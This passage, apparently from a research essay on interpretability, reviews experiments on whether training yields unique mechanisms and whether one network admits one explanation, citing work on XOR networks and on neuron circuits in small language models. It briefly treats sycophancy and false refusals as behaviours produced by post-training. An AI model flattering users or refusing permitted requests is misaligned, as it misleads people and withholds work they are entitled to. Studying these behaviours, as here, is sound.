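There is good evidence that a network's architecture and earlier training narrow the range of mechanisms it is likely to learn. Architecture strongly affects whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza algorithm for modular addition. In Tan and colleagues' two-stage fine-tuning experiment, associations from the first stage affected what the model learned from the same second-stage examples. Saphra also describes how networks tend to learn easy solutions first. This gives some reason to expect that post-training produces sycophancy by reusing features the base model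 already has.

The training signal narrows the possible mechanisms but doesn't leave only one. When Saphra's coauthors trained text classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the models fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently. The researchers also examined intermediate checkpoints to see whether one cluster simply contained models at an earlier stage of learning. Some models moved to the cluster that generalised better, but others became more firmly settled in the one they were already in.

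Results from those classifiers may not apply to large assistants. Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning one base model several times on the same refusals or preference pairs, with a different seed each time. They could then compare the resulting directions and give each model prompts like those in the three-policy table.

### Does one network have one explanation?

Even if training always led to the same network, researchers might not agree on how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

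Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give every correct answer when the rest is removed. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

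As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm method. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because the tasks had to share the same neurons. A language model is larger than these networks and trained on far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

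These counts probably exaggerate the practical problem, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as different explanations. Méloux and colleagues also point out that we may not need a unique explanation if the one we have predicts the network's behaviour and lets us control it. A developer who wants fewer false refusals might be satisfied with any intervention that works. The choice of explanation matters more when predicting behaviour on new prompts, because two explanations that fit the tested inputs may lead to different predictions.

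Some evidence suggests that real language models have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied three base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions. For example, copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from a question whose answer is Simba into a question about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar made the models prefer Simba. Such swaps worked on 28 of 32 model-question pairs, whereas swapping 12 random neurons never changed the preferred answer.

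Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was more confident (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff between these groups after seeing some of the data. He identified the separate subsets by comparing two token scores and did not check the text each would produce. Copying activations from an unrelated question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect is general disruption.

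Another of his experiments shows that the usual tests for validating such findings can mislead. In a model answering questions about capital cities, 12 selected neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Yet setting these neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also carried over to new questions. These zeroing results would normally suggest that the neurons are part of the mechanism for recalling capitals.

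The same control would be useful for refusal and sycophancy directions. Removing a direction can push activations to values they don't normally take. Replacing an activation's component along the direction with the value from a similar prompt would better show whether the direction carries information about harm or the user's opinion, or only a constant signal that later layers depend on.
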